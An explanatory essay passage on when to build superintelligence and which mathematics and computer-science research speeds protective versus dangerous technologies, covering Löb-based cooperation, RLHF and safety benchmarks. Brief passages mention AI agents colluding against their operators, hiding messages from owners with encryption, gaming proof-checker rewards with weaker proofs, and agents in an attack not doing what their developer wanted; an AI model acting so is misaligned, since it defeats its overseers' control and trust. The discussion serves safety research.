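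On Ord's figures, state risks from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, some 300 times less than a year of research removes. McAleese thought that if these were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much risk building up. At Ord's rate, the total would be about 3 per cent. But McAleese put the risk from other dangerous inventions at about 8 per cent over the century, so he didn't recommend waiting nearly that long. Even with those inventions included, a year's delay adds less than a tenth of a point if the risk is spread evenly over the century, while the extra year of research removes one point.

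The gains from delay are likely to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. Suppose the risk from AI starts at Ord's 10 per cent and research halves whatever remains every 20 years. After about 40 years, the risk from AI is down to 2.5 per cent, and further delay increases the total risk because another year of research removes less risk than the other dangers add. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. It also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk, so safer methods might encourage them to go ahead sooner.

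McAleese preferred to slow down both AI and the other dangerous technologies, which would give researchers more time without letting those technologies arrive before AI. Only speeding up AI would also make it arrive first, but would leave less time to prepare. His plan requires governments to coordinate on several fields at once, which he acknowledged might be difficult.

Those who consider only the interests of people already alive have another reason to hurry. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He finds that, from this perspective, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm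 than good.

Ordinary deaths, at about 0.75 per cent of the population a year, matter far more in this calculation than the risks from Beckstead's. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and Ord's other risks are included, a year's delay has to reduce AI risk by about 0.84 percentage points to save lives on average. McAleese's one point would just be enough, but Ord's 10 per cent halved over 20 years would not. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is one of the existing people it is meant to benefit. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that he was exploring what this ethical view implies because it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that he wasn't defending it as the correct one.

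### The risk is not spread evenly to 2100

Beckstead spread the other risks evenly over the years to 2100, although he expected them to start small and grow as technology advanced. This simplification matters much more if superintelligence is close. Moving its arrival from 2031 to 2030 removes only one year of the other risks, and that year's risk may be far below the average for the century.

Suppose the yearly risk from everything else starts at zero in 2015 and rises steadily, still adding up to 14 percentage points by 2100. In 2030 it is only 0.06 points, so a year of research worth 0.125 points is twice as valuable as a year's speed-up. The speed-up doesn't become more valuable until about 2047. Even the 2008 survey's figures therefore support delay if AI arrives soon and the other dangers come mostly later. In Beckstead's example, AI is due in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060, so bringing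 AI forward does not reduce the risk from nanotechnology.

Given the pace of AI progress, advanced AI is no longer so distant that a small acceleration would hardly affect how well people prepare, which was another possibility Beckstead raised. Amodei noted that AI now helps build its successors. If superintelligence is less than ten years away, there won't be time for Beckstead's 20 years of research without a delay. Beckstead also thought preparation might be more effective when AI was further along, which is Amodei's view too. A year of delay today may therefore be worth more than the average year in the 2015 calculation. But Beckstead noted that the same research could speed up AI more if AI was already close, so careless work does more harm too.

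One objection is that the other risks could be much larger than anyone thinks. *Superintelligence 27* describes an argument from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect roughly $10^{22}$ stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop almost every planet from producing one. The obstacle may be that life rarely begins, in which case humanity is already past it. If the obstacle is still ahead, it probably isn't a runaway AI that takes over the galaxy, because astronomers would see that too. An unknown danger that comes before superintelligence would then be more likely, which favours developing superintelligence sooner.

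Readers of the guide answered that an AI could destroy its makers without going into space. One of them also doubted that the known risks were deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, and took this as evidence that we have already passed the obstacle. The original argument is a reason to be less confident in low estimates of other risks, but it doesn't identify a technology that AI should arrive before.

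### A century of inventions in ten years

AI may also make dangerous technologies arrive sooner, whereas in Beckstead's model they come at their own pace until AI makes them safe. Tomasik raised part of this problem in 2015, warning that more powerful narrow AI might let smaller groups do more damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse now think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

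"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that AI could make technological progress ten times faster for a decade. That would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, because new ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number of human researchers grows by only about 4 per cent a year. By the paper's estimate, once AI can do their work, its total research effort would grow at least fivefold a year, even if companies could no longer train larger models. Over ten years, that is about a ten-million-fold increase, which the paper argues leaves plenty of room for delays caused by experiments and equipment.

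But a century of progress on average could be uneven across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the average could be that high even without any progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that people rarely estimate how hard it would be to develop particular technologies, such as nanotechnology or extremely dangerous bioweapons. Without those estimates, nobody can say which would come first.

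By speeding up progress, advanced AI would make the order of technologies harder to control. If everything sped up tenfold, a vaccine that would have come five years before a virus would come only six months before it. Some kinds of work would also speed up more than others. As an invented example, suppose that at today's pace, designing a deadly virus would take ten years of research, and fitting air filters in most buildings would take three years of construction. If both efforts start now, the filters are ready seven years before the virus. If AI makes the research ten times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the virus is possible after one year, two years before the filters are ready.

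Faster progress would give governments less time to correct the order in which technologies arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

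If weaker AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies, delaying only a superintelligence that could protect people from them can do harm. With the survey's 14 points of risk spread evenly to 2100, a ten-year delay exposes people to 1.6 points of that risk. If weaker AI makes the other dangers arrive ten times faster, all 14 points arrive within eight and a half years, before the delay ends. Slowing the weaker AI as well would keep the other dangers closer to their old pace. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing AI research.

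MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left to a safe superintelligence. They expect nanotechnology to come late in the acceleration of technological progress, so preparing for it now has limited value. But new bioweapons might appear before superintelligence does, and treaties may take years to negotiate even with its advice. Bostrom's preferred order, with superintelligence first, would then protect people against nanotechnology, but superintelligence could arrive too late to help against engineered viruses.

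MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't think the order in which AI applications arrive is inevitable, because AI companies decide which ones get major investment. Collecting the right data, for instance, could bring a useful application forward by a few months. Suppose AI that can detect new viruses would otherwise arrive two months after AI that helps people design them. Bringing the detection AI forward by four months would put it two months ahead, without changing when superintelligence arrives. Hospitals and wastewater plants would still have to be using the detection AI by the time the design AI arrived.

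## Choosing a research field, and the case of mathematics

A student who is choosing a doctorate usually can't pick an application as specific as air filters. She picks a field, and most fields help both protective and dangerous technologies. Suppose a year of her work would bring a protective technology forward by $a$ days and the danger it guards against by $b$ days. The gap between them was $t_D-t_P$, and it becomes

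$$(t_D-b)-(t_P-a)=(t_D-t_P)+(a-b).$$

Only the difference $a-b$ affects the order. A year's work in a field that brings both technologies forward by ten days leaves the gap between them the same. If she instead joins a field where a year's work brings protection forward by three days and the danger by one, the gap grows by two days. The first field looks five times as productive when judged by the total, $a+b$.

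The difference is harder to estimate when both numbers are large. If each ten-day estimate could be off by five days, the effect could be anything from ten days worse to ten days better. If the estimates of three days and one day could each be off by a day, the effect is between zero and four days.

A field may also affect several dangers at once. A statistician's new method might help health agencies spot outbreaks and also help companies train AI. She then has to estimate $a-b$ for each danger and give more weight to the dangers where a day matters more. If AI is a much greater risk than a virus, gaining three days against the virus doesn't make up for losing three days on AI.

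Two days is a small gain, but 500 people who each added two days would together add almost three years. In practice the gains wouldn't simply add up, because each person's choice changes what other people do.

### What would have happened anyway

Christiano (2013), in *Contributing to tech progress*, discussed several ways this happens. Funding one area raises researchers' pay, so some of the area's new staff come from other areas. Researchers also tend to take the most attractive problems first, which leaves less attractive ones for the next person. But someone who solves a problem that was holding up everyone else can speed up a whole field, and success can bring the field prestige and more recruits.

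Let $d$ be the value of $a-b$ for a particular job, and $r$ the chance that the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Let $d'$ be the value of $a-b$ for whatever that other person does instead, and $d''$ the value for whatever the newcomer would have done. Her counterfactual effect on the gap is

$$(1-r)\,d+r\,d'-d''.$$

Suppose the job is worth two days, there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else would have taken it, and her own alternative would have had no effect on the gap. If the other candidate also ends up in neutral work, she adds 0.8 of a day. If the other candidate goes to a laboratory where each year of work shortens the gap by a day, she adds 0.2 of a day, or about five hours. If the other candidate finds an equally protective job, she adds the full two days. *Replaceability* (Christiano, 2013) considers the same effects for careers in general, including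 effects on the job market and other sectors, as well as the skills and values that make a person hard to replace.

Bottlenecks can matter more than any of these considerations. Suppose a virus detector needs a new sensor, which will take eight years, and a new statistical method, which will take five. If a mathematician finishes the method a year early, the detector still has to wait for the sensor, but if an engineer finishes the sensor a year early, the detector arrives a year sooner.

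### Tomasik's guess about the pure sciences

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik guessed that popularising pure sciences such as mathematics, physics and palaeontology does more good than harm. He was less sure about computer science, neuroscience and AI, which have more technological applications. Popular science tells people what is coming and helps them think about how to respond. It also attracts people into science, where they may make discoveries faster than society can handle. Popularising a pure science still has the first effect, but the discoveries are less likely to lead to dangerous technologies.

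Tomasik also thought the hard sciences teach clear thinking that can resolve philosophical confusions, but he still expected social science to do more good for the same effort. When considering what to tell a cousin who was choosing a degree, he thought these arguments slightly favoured physics with philosophy over electrical engineering.

This is a guess about popularising mathematics, and Tomasik mainly wanted to reduce suffering, which is not quite the same as reducing existential risk. A popular book on prime numbers mostly affects how its readers think, but a career in number theory also produces theorems. The guess applies to research only if theorems rarely affect dangerous technologies, or affect them too late to matter.

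### From theorems to technologies

*Math after AI*, an essay on the future of mathematics, quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy's claim from 1940 that "Real mathematics has no effects on war." Hardy gave number theory and relativity as examples, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a warlike use for either for many years. Public-key cryptography now depends on number theory, and satellite navigation, which guides missiles, depends on relativity.

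Public-key cryptography lets people send secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. One common method uses a theorem about remainders that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. The receiver might publish the numbers 33 and 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3 to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver knows that 33 is 3 times 11, and can use this to work out a secret exponent, 7. Raising 31 to the power of 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor quickly.

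This encryption protects banks and hospitals, but criminals also use it to hide their messages and lock their victims' files. A fast way to factor large numbers would be a beautiful piece of pure mathematics, and it would also break the encryption. Euler couldn't have estimated $a$ or $b$ for any of this, since nobody built such a cipher until the 1970s.

A lag of two centuries makes both numbers small as well as unpredictable. Suppose that theorems that eventually find a use take 100 years on average to do so, with the same chance each year that the wait ends. Only about 18 per cent of them would find a use within 20 years. If the dangerous technologies arrive in that time, the other 82 per cent would find a use too late to affect the order. *Math after AI* draws a different lesson from the same history: it would be unwise to remove people from the research, because its benefits are so slow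 and hard to predict that nobody could soon check whether machines were producing the same value. That is a good reason to keep mathematics going, but not a reason to expect it to help protective technologies more than dangerous ones.

Other mathematics has a direct use. *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes a question for statisticians and mathematicians about Ord's argument that natural risks must be low because humans have survived so long. Our species has lasted roughly 2,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction were 1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 500 million. But only survivors can make this argument. If millions of intelligent species evolved and most of them died out, the few that survived by luck would also have long histories. Some experts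 think they have resolved this problem. The answer affects estimates of how dangerous it is to delay new technology, and it's hard to see how it could help anyone build a weapon.

Faster arithmetic is a direct use of mathematics that helps both sides. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an AI system that found new, faster ways to multiply small matrices (grids of numbers). Small reductions in the work can compound when programs apply such a method repeatedly. Since 1969, mathematicians have known how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Dividing a matrix with 1,024 rows into quarters ten times over, and using this method each time, leaves $(7/8)^{10}$, or about 26 per cent, of the multiplications, although the method also needs extra additions, which make the real reduction in work smaller. Training AI consists largely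 of multiplying matrices, but so do many scientific simulations. Such a result could therefore have large values of both $a$ and $b$, and $b$ may well be larger because AI companies do so much of this arithmetic.

Tools for checking proofs are also dual use. Lean, a widely used one, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Mathematicians can use it to catch errors, and engineers can use similar tools to verify software. AI developers can also use Lean to reward a model automatically for each correct proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that companies now use rewards of this kind to make models better at mathematics and programming. He also warns that a system may produce a correct proof of a weaker statement than its user intended, which Lean can't detect.

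### Mathematics for AI safety

The mathematician Lionel Levine wants his colleagues to choose problems partly for their effect on humanity, above all through AI. He is looking for mathematics that would help people understand what happens inside AI systems, steer them reliably and get them to cooperate with people and one another. His survey gives open problems that mathematicians can start on without experience in AI safety.

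One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing AI developers, but between two programs that can read each other's code before they cooperate or defect. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject an equally trustworthy program with different formatting. A program called FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, it seems that neither could start, because each would first need a proof about the other.

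Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, solves this. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof in ordinary arithmetic. The theorem says that if arithmetic can prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, then it can prove $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ has a proof, each program will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and will then cooperate too, which makes $\varphi$ true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove $\varphi$, and both programs cooperate. FairBot also can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as arithmetic proves only true things about what the programs do.

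AI agents that will soon trade and negotiate with each other might use such methods to keep agreements. Levine acknowledges that the agents might also use these methods to collude against the people they work for, so $b$ is not zero even here.

Another example is how neural networks store concepts. A network with only thousands of dimensions in each layer seems to represent millions of concepts, and one hypothesis is that it stores them as directions that overlap slightly. In two dimensions, the directions for five concepts can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring concepts are active together, reading either one gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the other adds $\cos 72^\circ$, or 0.31. The error is tolerable if few concepts are active at once.

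Mathematicians had already studied a similar problem for another purpose, reconstructing signals from few measurements. They showed that if at most $s$ of $m$ possible components are active, a number of measurements proportional to $s\log(m/s)$ is enough to recover them exactly. For 50 active concepts out of a million, that is about 500 times a constant. To apply the theorem, however, researchers must know the directions in advance, and a trained network doesn't come with a list of them. Levine asks when researchers could find the directions from the network's activity alone. The results on signals date from the 2000s, so they took about two decades to reach AI safety, compared with two centuries for Euler's work.

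Mathematics can also show what people could learn about an AI system from its behaviour alone. Suppose a system must choose between treatments A and B, only one of which can work, and it can't see which. Experimenters set the chance that A is the one that can work. If the system tries to cure as many patients as possible and switches from B to A when that chance reaches 40 per cent, it behaves as if A, when it can work, cures 1.5 times as many patients as B does when B can work. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt extends this method to recover an approximate model of cause and effect from any system that performs well under enough such changes. The method requires people to know the system's goal already, because otherwise many combinations of goals and beliefs would fit the same behaviour.

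This kind of theory was a large part of AI safety a decade ago, before language models drew most researchers towards experiments. Its defenders argue that many of those experiments study problems theorists had described years earlier. They also think laws and supervision could keep roughly human-level AI under control for a decade or two, leaving time to develop the theory that much more powerful systems will need. Mathematicians need little computing power, and many would be less useful as engineers, so their work need not take much away from experiments.

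The main objection is that there may not be enough time. Some people who do this research also worry that a theory of how an ideal agent plans might help someone build a better planner, and they can't always tell in advance which ideas are safe to publish. Others think the central problems aren't yet mathematical. As 80,000 Hours points out, standard models of decision-making treat an agent's mind as though it were outside the physical universe. Replacing that assumption may take philosophical progress before there is a theorem to prove.

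Suppose a year of experimental safety research brings protection forward by four days and more capable AI forward by three, a net gain of one day. A year of theory brings capable AI forward by only 0.2 days. It brings protection forward by 1.5 days if the theory is ready in time, which has probability $q$, and otherwise not at all. Its expected net gain is $1.5q-0.2$ days. With these invented numbers, theory is better than nothing if $q$ is above about 13 per cent, but better than experiments only if $q$ is above 80 per cent. Anything that delays advanced AI raises $q$ and strengthens the case for theory.

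### What AI's results of 2026 change

AI systems can now do some of this work. While checking one of Levine's open problems, an AI model found a gap in the published proof of a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited running time. Andrew Critch, who had published the theorem in 2019, corrected the proof.

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts the early events. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. OpenAI then announced solutions to ten more open problems. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, describes how OpenAI announced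 a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September. It reportedly used up to 10,000 AI agents to find the solution. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts the total at 722 papers on 372 open problems, which mathematicians have been trying to digest since. Klainerman thinks many of the claimed results are correct.

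These results greatly reduce the counterfactual effect of solving a known open problem. If the chance that someone else proves a theorem is 2.5 per cent a year, close to the rate in Clancy's surveys of academics, the average wait is 40 years. If AI raises that chance to 50 per cent (an invented figure), a human proof brings the theorem forward by an average of two years instead of 40. This shrinks $a$ and $b$ alike, so choosing a theorem for its protective uses or avoiding one for its dangers achieves much less.

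Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work this applies to. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do" very soon. Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes, calls such confident predictions irresponsible. He argues that the core of mathematics is finding concepts, and compares the nineteenth-century mathematicians Niels Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained which equations have such solutions by studying the symmetries among their roots. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

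Tsimerman is unconvinced that AI can't build theories, since people used to say that it would never do research mathematics. Greg Burnham, who studies AI's abilities at Epoch AI, thinks the evidence so far fits either view. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue on the future of the profession, takes as an axiom that AI alone can solve anything a person and an AI can solve together. It compares this to chess, where teams of a person and a computer began to lose whenever the person overruled the computer. It still argues that society will want human experts.

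Someone who wants to affect the order of technologies has little reason to race AI to solve a famous open problem. Stating a new problem may do more, because people can't set AI to work on a problem until someone has stated it. A mathematician who turns a vague worry about AI into a precise conjecture might bring the answer forward by years. AI is already doing part of this work too. In one night, Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems for Levine, and another model checked which ones were clear, unsolved and relevant. Levine's contribution was to decide that the problems should be about safety.

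Understanding the answers may also remain valuable. The mathematician Terence Tao said in July that AI was very close to proving and verifying a major result that no human could explain. This is a problem for mathematics, though perhaps not for most technology, since an engineer can use a faster algorithm without following its proof. It is more serious for AI safety, because someone has to judge whether a theorem's assumptions hold for the system a company wants to release, which is hard without understanding the theorem.

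### Helping AI by doing mathematics

Tomasik's guess depended on pure mathematics being far from technology, but the two have moved closer since 2015. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports an argument by Xiaoyu He, a mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI. He thinks better mathematical ability has helped speed up AI research, and that universities are one of the main sources of staff for AI laboratories. If he is right, pure mathematics can make dangerous AI arrive sooner even when nobody applies its theorems.

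The size of this effect depends on what a mathematician produces. One more paper makes little difference to a model that trains on most of the existing literature. A set of hard test problems could matter far more, because companies can use it to find the weaknesses of every new model. It could also warn the public about what AI can do, so its effect on the gap isn't obvious. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) urges mathematicians to go beyond designing such tests and take an active part in deploying AI for their own purposes. That advice is meant to help mathematics, but following it could speed up AI further. Nobody has measured by how many days a test or a proof-checking tool speeds up AI progress.

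Mathematicians who leave for AI companies probably have a larger effect. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey was informal, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. But almost all of the answers came in before OpenAI's mass release, and the release could have raised the figure.

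The effect on the gap depends on where these people go. Suppose each one who joins a safety team adds two days a year to the gap, and each one who works on making AI more capable takes away one. More than a third of those who go into AI must then choose safety for the shift to help overall. The real threshold could be much higher, since a safety researcher's ideas may also make AI more capable, and companies may find a leading theorist harder to replace than an ordinary engineer.

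Tsimerman joined OpenAI's safety team and said he was using the publicity from his medal to direct as many people as he could into AI safety. This is the prestige effect in Christiano's list, and it could easily outweigh the effect of his own research. If he makes ten mathematicians each 10 percentage points more likely to do safety work, he adds one safety researcher on average.

### Results or skills

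If a student chooses mathematics for the skills it teaches and does not intend to rely on its theorems, $a-b$ for mathematical research matters less than $a-b$ for the jobs that follow. Her own career plans also matter more than the average for her degree. Suppose mathematics graduates have a 20 per cent chance of working on safety, which adds two days a year, a 30 per cent chance of making AI more capable, which subtracts one, and a 50 per cent chance of doing neither. The average graduate then adds 0.1 of a day a year. A student who has decided to take only safety or neutral jobs, with an equal chance of each, adds one day a year.

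The skills seem to transfer. Levine lists a month-long course that introduces mathematicians to the theory of AI safety, and programmes that pair newcomers with mentors for a first project. Tsimerman's forecast is a problem for this plan, because a student who starts a doctorate now may finish it after AI has become better at everything she learned. He advises students to keep learning and to engage with AI, because nobody knows how the world will turn out. *Math after AI* adds that people will need education more as AI becomes more powerful, if they are to stay in control of their future.

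The two reasons for choosing mathematics can also lead to different choices of project. A student who cares about results would waste a year by spending it on a theorem that AI could prove next week. But the work may still teach her to state a problem exactly and notice a hidden assumption, which she would need to do to judge an AI system's claims about its own safety. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and her colleagues urged supervisors to keep giving students such projects. The respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation for an older student, who then became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

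## Computer science: which subfields help and which may harm

Two doctoral students in computer science may affect protection and danger very differently if one designs faster chips and the other proves that a pacemaker's software can never stall. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik warned that his verdicts on whole categories of technology were broad averages with many exceptions. He thought people choosing a career would learn far more by analysing the particular work. The work's value still depends on how many more days it takes off the wait for protection than off the wait for the danger.

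### Hardware

Tomasik listed computer hardware among the technologies that are probably bad to accelerate, mainly for reasons from Bostrom's 2014 book. Faster chips could bring general AI sooner, leaving people less time to prepare. They may also lead developers to rely on brute force rather than understanding, which would make the resulting systems harder to predict. An abrupt jump in AI capability is more likely if hardware advances ahead of software. Cheap computing also lets more groups, including extreme ones, build powerful AI.

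Tomasik wasn't sure whether brute-force methods make AI harder to control. Copying a human brain is one such method, but the copy might be easier to control than an AI built on mathematical principles. Today's language models fit both views, because they learned from human writing and can discuss human values, but their makers can't explain most of what happens inside them.

But protective work needs computers too. Health agencies use them to look for viruses in wastewater, and safety researchers use them for experiments. Tomasik accepted that the internet may spread wisdom, but he was unsure how much slightly better hardware would add. Slow chip development could also cause abrupt jumps. If software is ahead of hardware, slow chip development holds back methods that people already have, and a new generation of chips could make them all usable at once.

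It therefore matters how much of AI's progress comes from chips. 80,000 Hours suggests studying this by comparing different versions of the software for problems such as chess. Suppose that each year chips provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as useful. Together they multiply what a dollar buys by 4.2 each year. A year without better chips then sets AI back by $\ln 1.4/\ln 4.2$ of a year, or about 12 weeks. If the two numbers were swapped, the delay would be about 40 weeks.

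Some hardware work is an exception to Tomasik's verdict. For example, Buterin's plan for AI chips that stop working without weekly approval needs chip designers.

### More capable machine learning

General improvements in machine learning help people who design vaccines, but they also bring dangerous AI closer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents but could do more harm if people use them maliciously. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people may judge less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

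More capable AI models may also be easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 tests of AI agents' behaviour, reports preliminary evidence of this from several of the tests. A specific application, such as a virus detector, is therefore a safer choice.

### Security, verification and cryptography

A tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, but repairing flaws is more clearly helpful. So is protecting AI companies from theft, because if a rival can steal a company's best model, the company gains little time by delaying its next one.

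Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Testing can't establish this for most programs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible inputs, and a machine checking a billion a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to finish. A proof covers every input. It is also less useful to attackers than a list of flaws, because it shows that a certain kind of flaw doesn't exist.

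The main obstacle has been the labor required. In 2009, Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, and at that rate a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this labor, and Buterin includes such proofs among the defensive technologies he wants to speed up.

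However, a proof shows only that software meets its specification, which may not rule out every harm. A bank could prove that no transfer makes a balance negative, and a thief with a stolen password could still empty an account. Nobody knows how to specify "harmless" for a language model, so it is easier to verify the software around an AI than the AI itself. Verification research can also speed up the development of dangerous AI, since AI developers use proof checkers to reward models during training.

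Cryptography could help governments check whether developers are complying with an agreement on AI. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its training records, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. Inspectors who read the records later could then confirm that nobody had rewritten them, but not that the records were accurate to begin with. Encryption also protects hospitals, but it hides criminals and could let AI agents exchange messages that their owners can't read.

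### Critch's ratings of 2020

Research on human-computer interaction could help an operator notice that an AI agent is about to delete the wrong files, but it could also help a company build a chatbot that lonely people can't stop using. The researcher Andrew Critch thought a related field, human-robot interaction, did more good than harm. He wanted most AI researchers to move into it because they would have to think about real people's desires and vulnerabilities, though he had also seen work in the field that aimed to deceive people.

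In a 2020 essay, Critch rated ten areas of AI research on how much each one helps to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe comparable to human extinction. He also scored each area's educational value for people thinking about such risks and how neglected it was, with a forecast for 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
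|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making AI's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-makers) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
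| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

All scores are out of ten.

Critch thought computer scientists could help most by making good regulation possible. Governments rarely demand what companies can plausibly call impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand more easily if a method for meeting it is ten years away than if it is one year away or already exists. Researchers who publish a working method early therefore shorten the wait for a law. For this reason, he rated interpretability and accountability highly. He noted that drug companies need permission and outside audits to work with dangerous viruses, while a technology company could experiment in private with potentially dangerous AI.

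He gave preference learning a low score because of the same concern. Companies would use it to give consumers products they want, which would speed up sales of powerful AI and leave less time to negotiate treaties. He extended this objection to AI alignment, the work of getting a system to do what a person or institution wants. He thought that aligning each system with its own user wouldn't make a world full of such systems safe. If people perform some operation with AI a million times, each one must have a 99.99994 per cent chance of being safe for there to be even a 55 per cent chance that none causes a disaster.

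Some of Critch's views have held up well. In their 2026 letter, AI employees complained that the world lacked the technical tools to pace progress, which is the kind of gap Critch wanted researchers to fill. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, though no law requires it. Preference learning became a standard part of commercial AI, as he expected. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI still couldn't get its own agents to do what it wanted, so a score of 1 for work on this problem looks too low. The attack also involved many agents working together, which was one of the dangers Critch had in mind.

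### Training AI on people's judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main example of safety research that made AI more useful to companies. People first compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers then fit a second model that gives each answer a score $r$, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, about 73 per cent of people should prefer A. The developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores. People dislike insults and dangerous advice, and they like correct code and clear explanations, so this training can make a model both more polite and more valuable.

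Critics of this research argue that it made ChatGPT possible, and that ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought money and competitors into AI years before the world was ready. Christiano, who had helped develop the method at OpenAI, defended it in a January 2023 essay. He argued that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more important. He expected safety researchers to contribute little to progress in capability, since there were few of them and they weren't trying to speed it up. Holding the method back could also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made the change more abrupt when they found out.

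He thought RLHF research was useful mainly because it made later work possible. Having people judge a model's actions is the simplest plausible way to align it, and he believed researchers had to get this working before they could study harder cases, such as actions too complicated for people to judge. He didn't claim that all RLHF research was good.

The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without RLHF. Suppose RLHF brought popular chatbots forward by six months, and the extra investment made AI progress 20 per cent faster for those six months. Dangerous AI would then arrive about five weeks sooner. Christiano's side would say imitation could have produced the same chatbots within a month or two, which cuts the figure to between one and two weeks. Critics would say the investment kept growing because of the early start. The work helped on balance only if it brought protection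 forward by more than it brought dangerous AI forward, and nobody has measured either number.

Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. RLHF is one such technique, but so is rewarding models for correct proofs and working programs, which needs no human judgement. A student who improves RLHF today probably has little effect on either safety or capability, because every large AI company already pays people to do it.

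### Do safety tests measure safety?

If a company's new model scores better on a safety test, the company may have made it safer or just more capable. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, call it "safetywashing" to present the second as the first. To see which tests allow this, they put the scores of many models on capability tests into a table $B$, with one row for each model, and adjusted every column to have the same average and spread. They then found the weighting of the tests, $\mathrm{PC}_1$, along which the models differ most. Model $i$'s capability score is

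$$C_i=(B\cdot\mathrm{PC}_1)_i.$$

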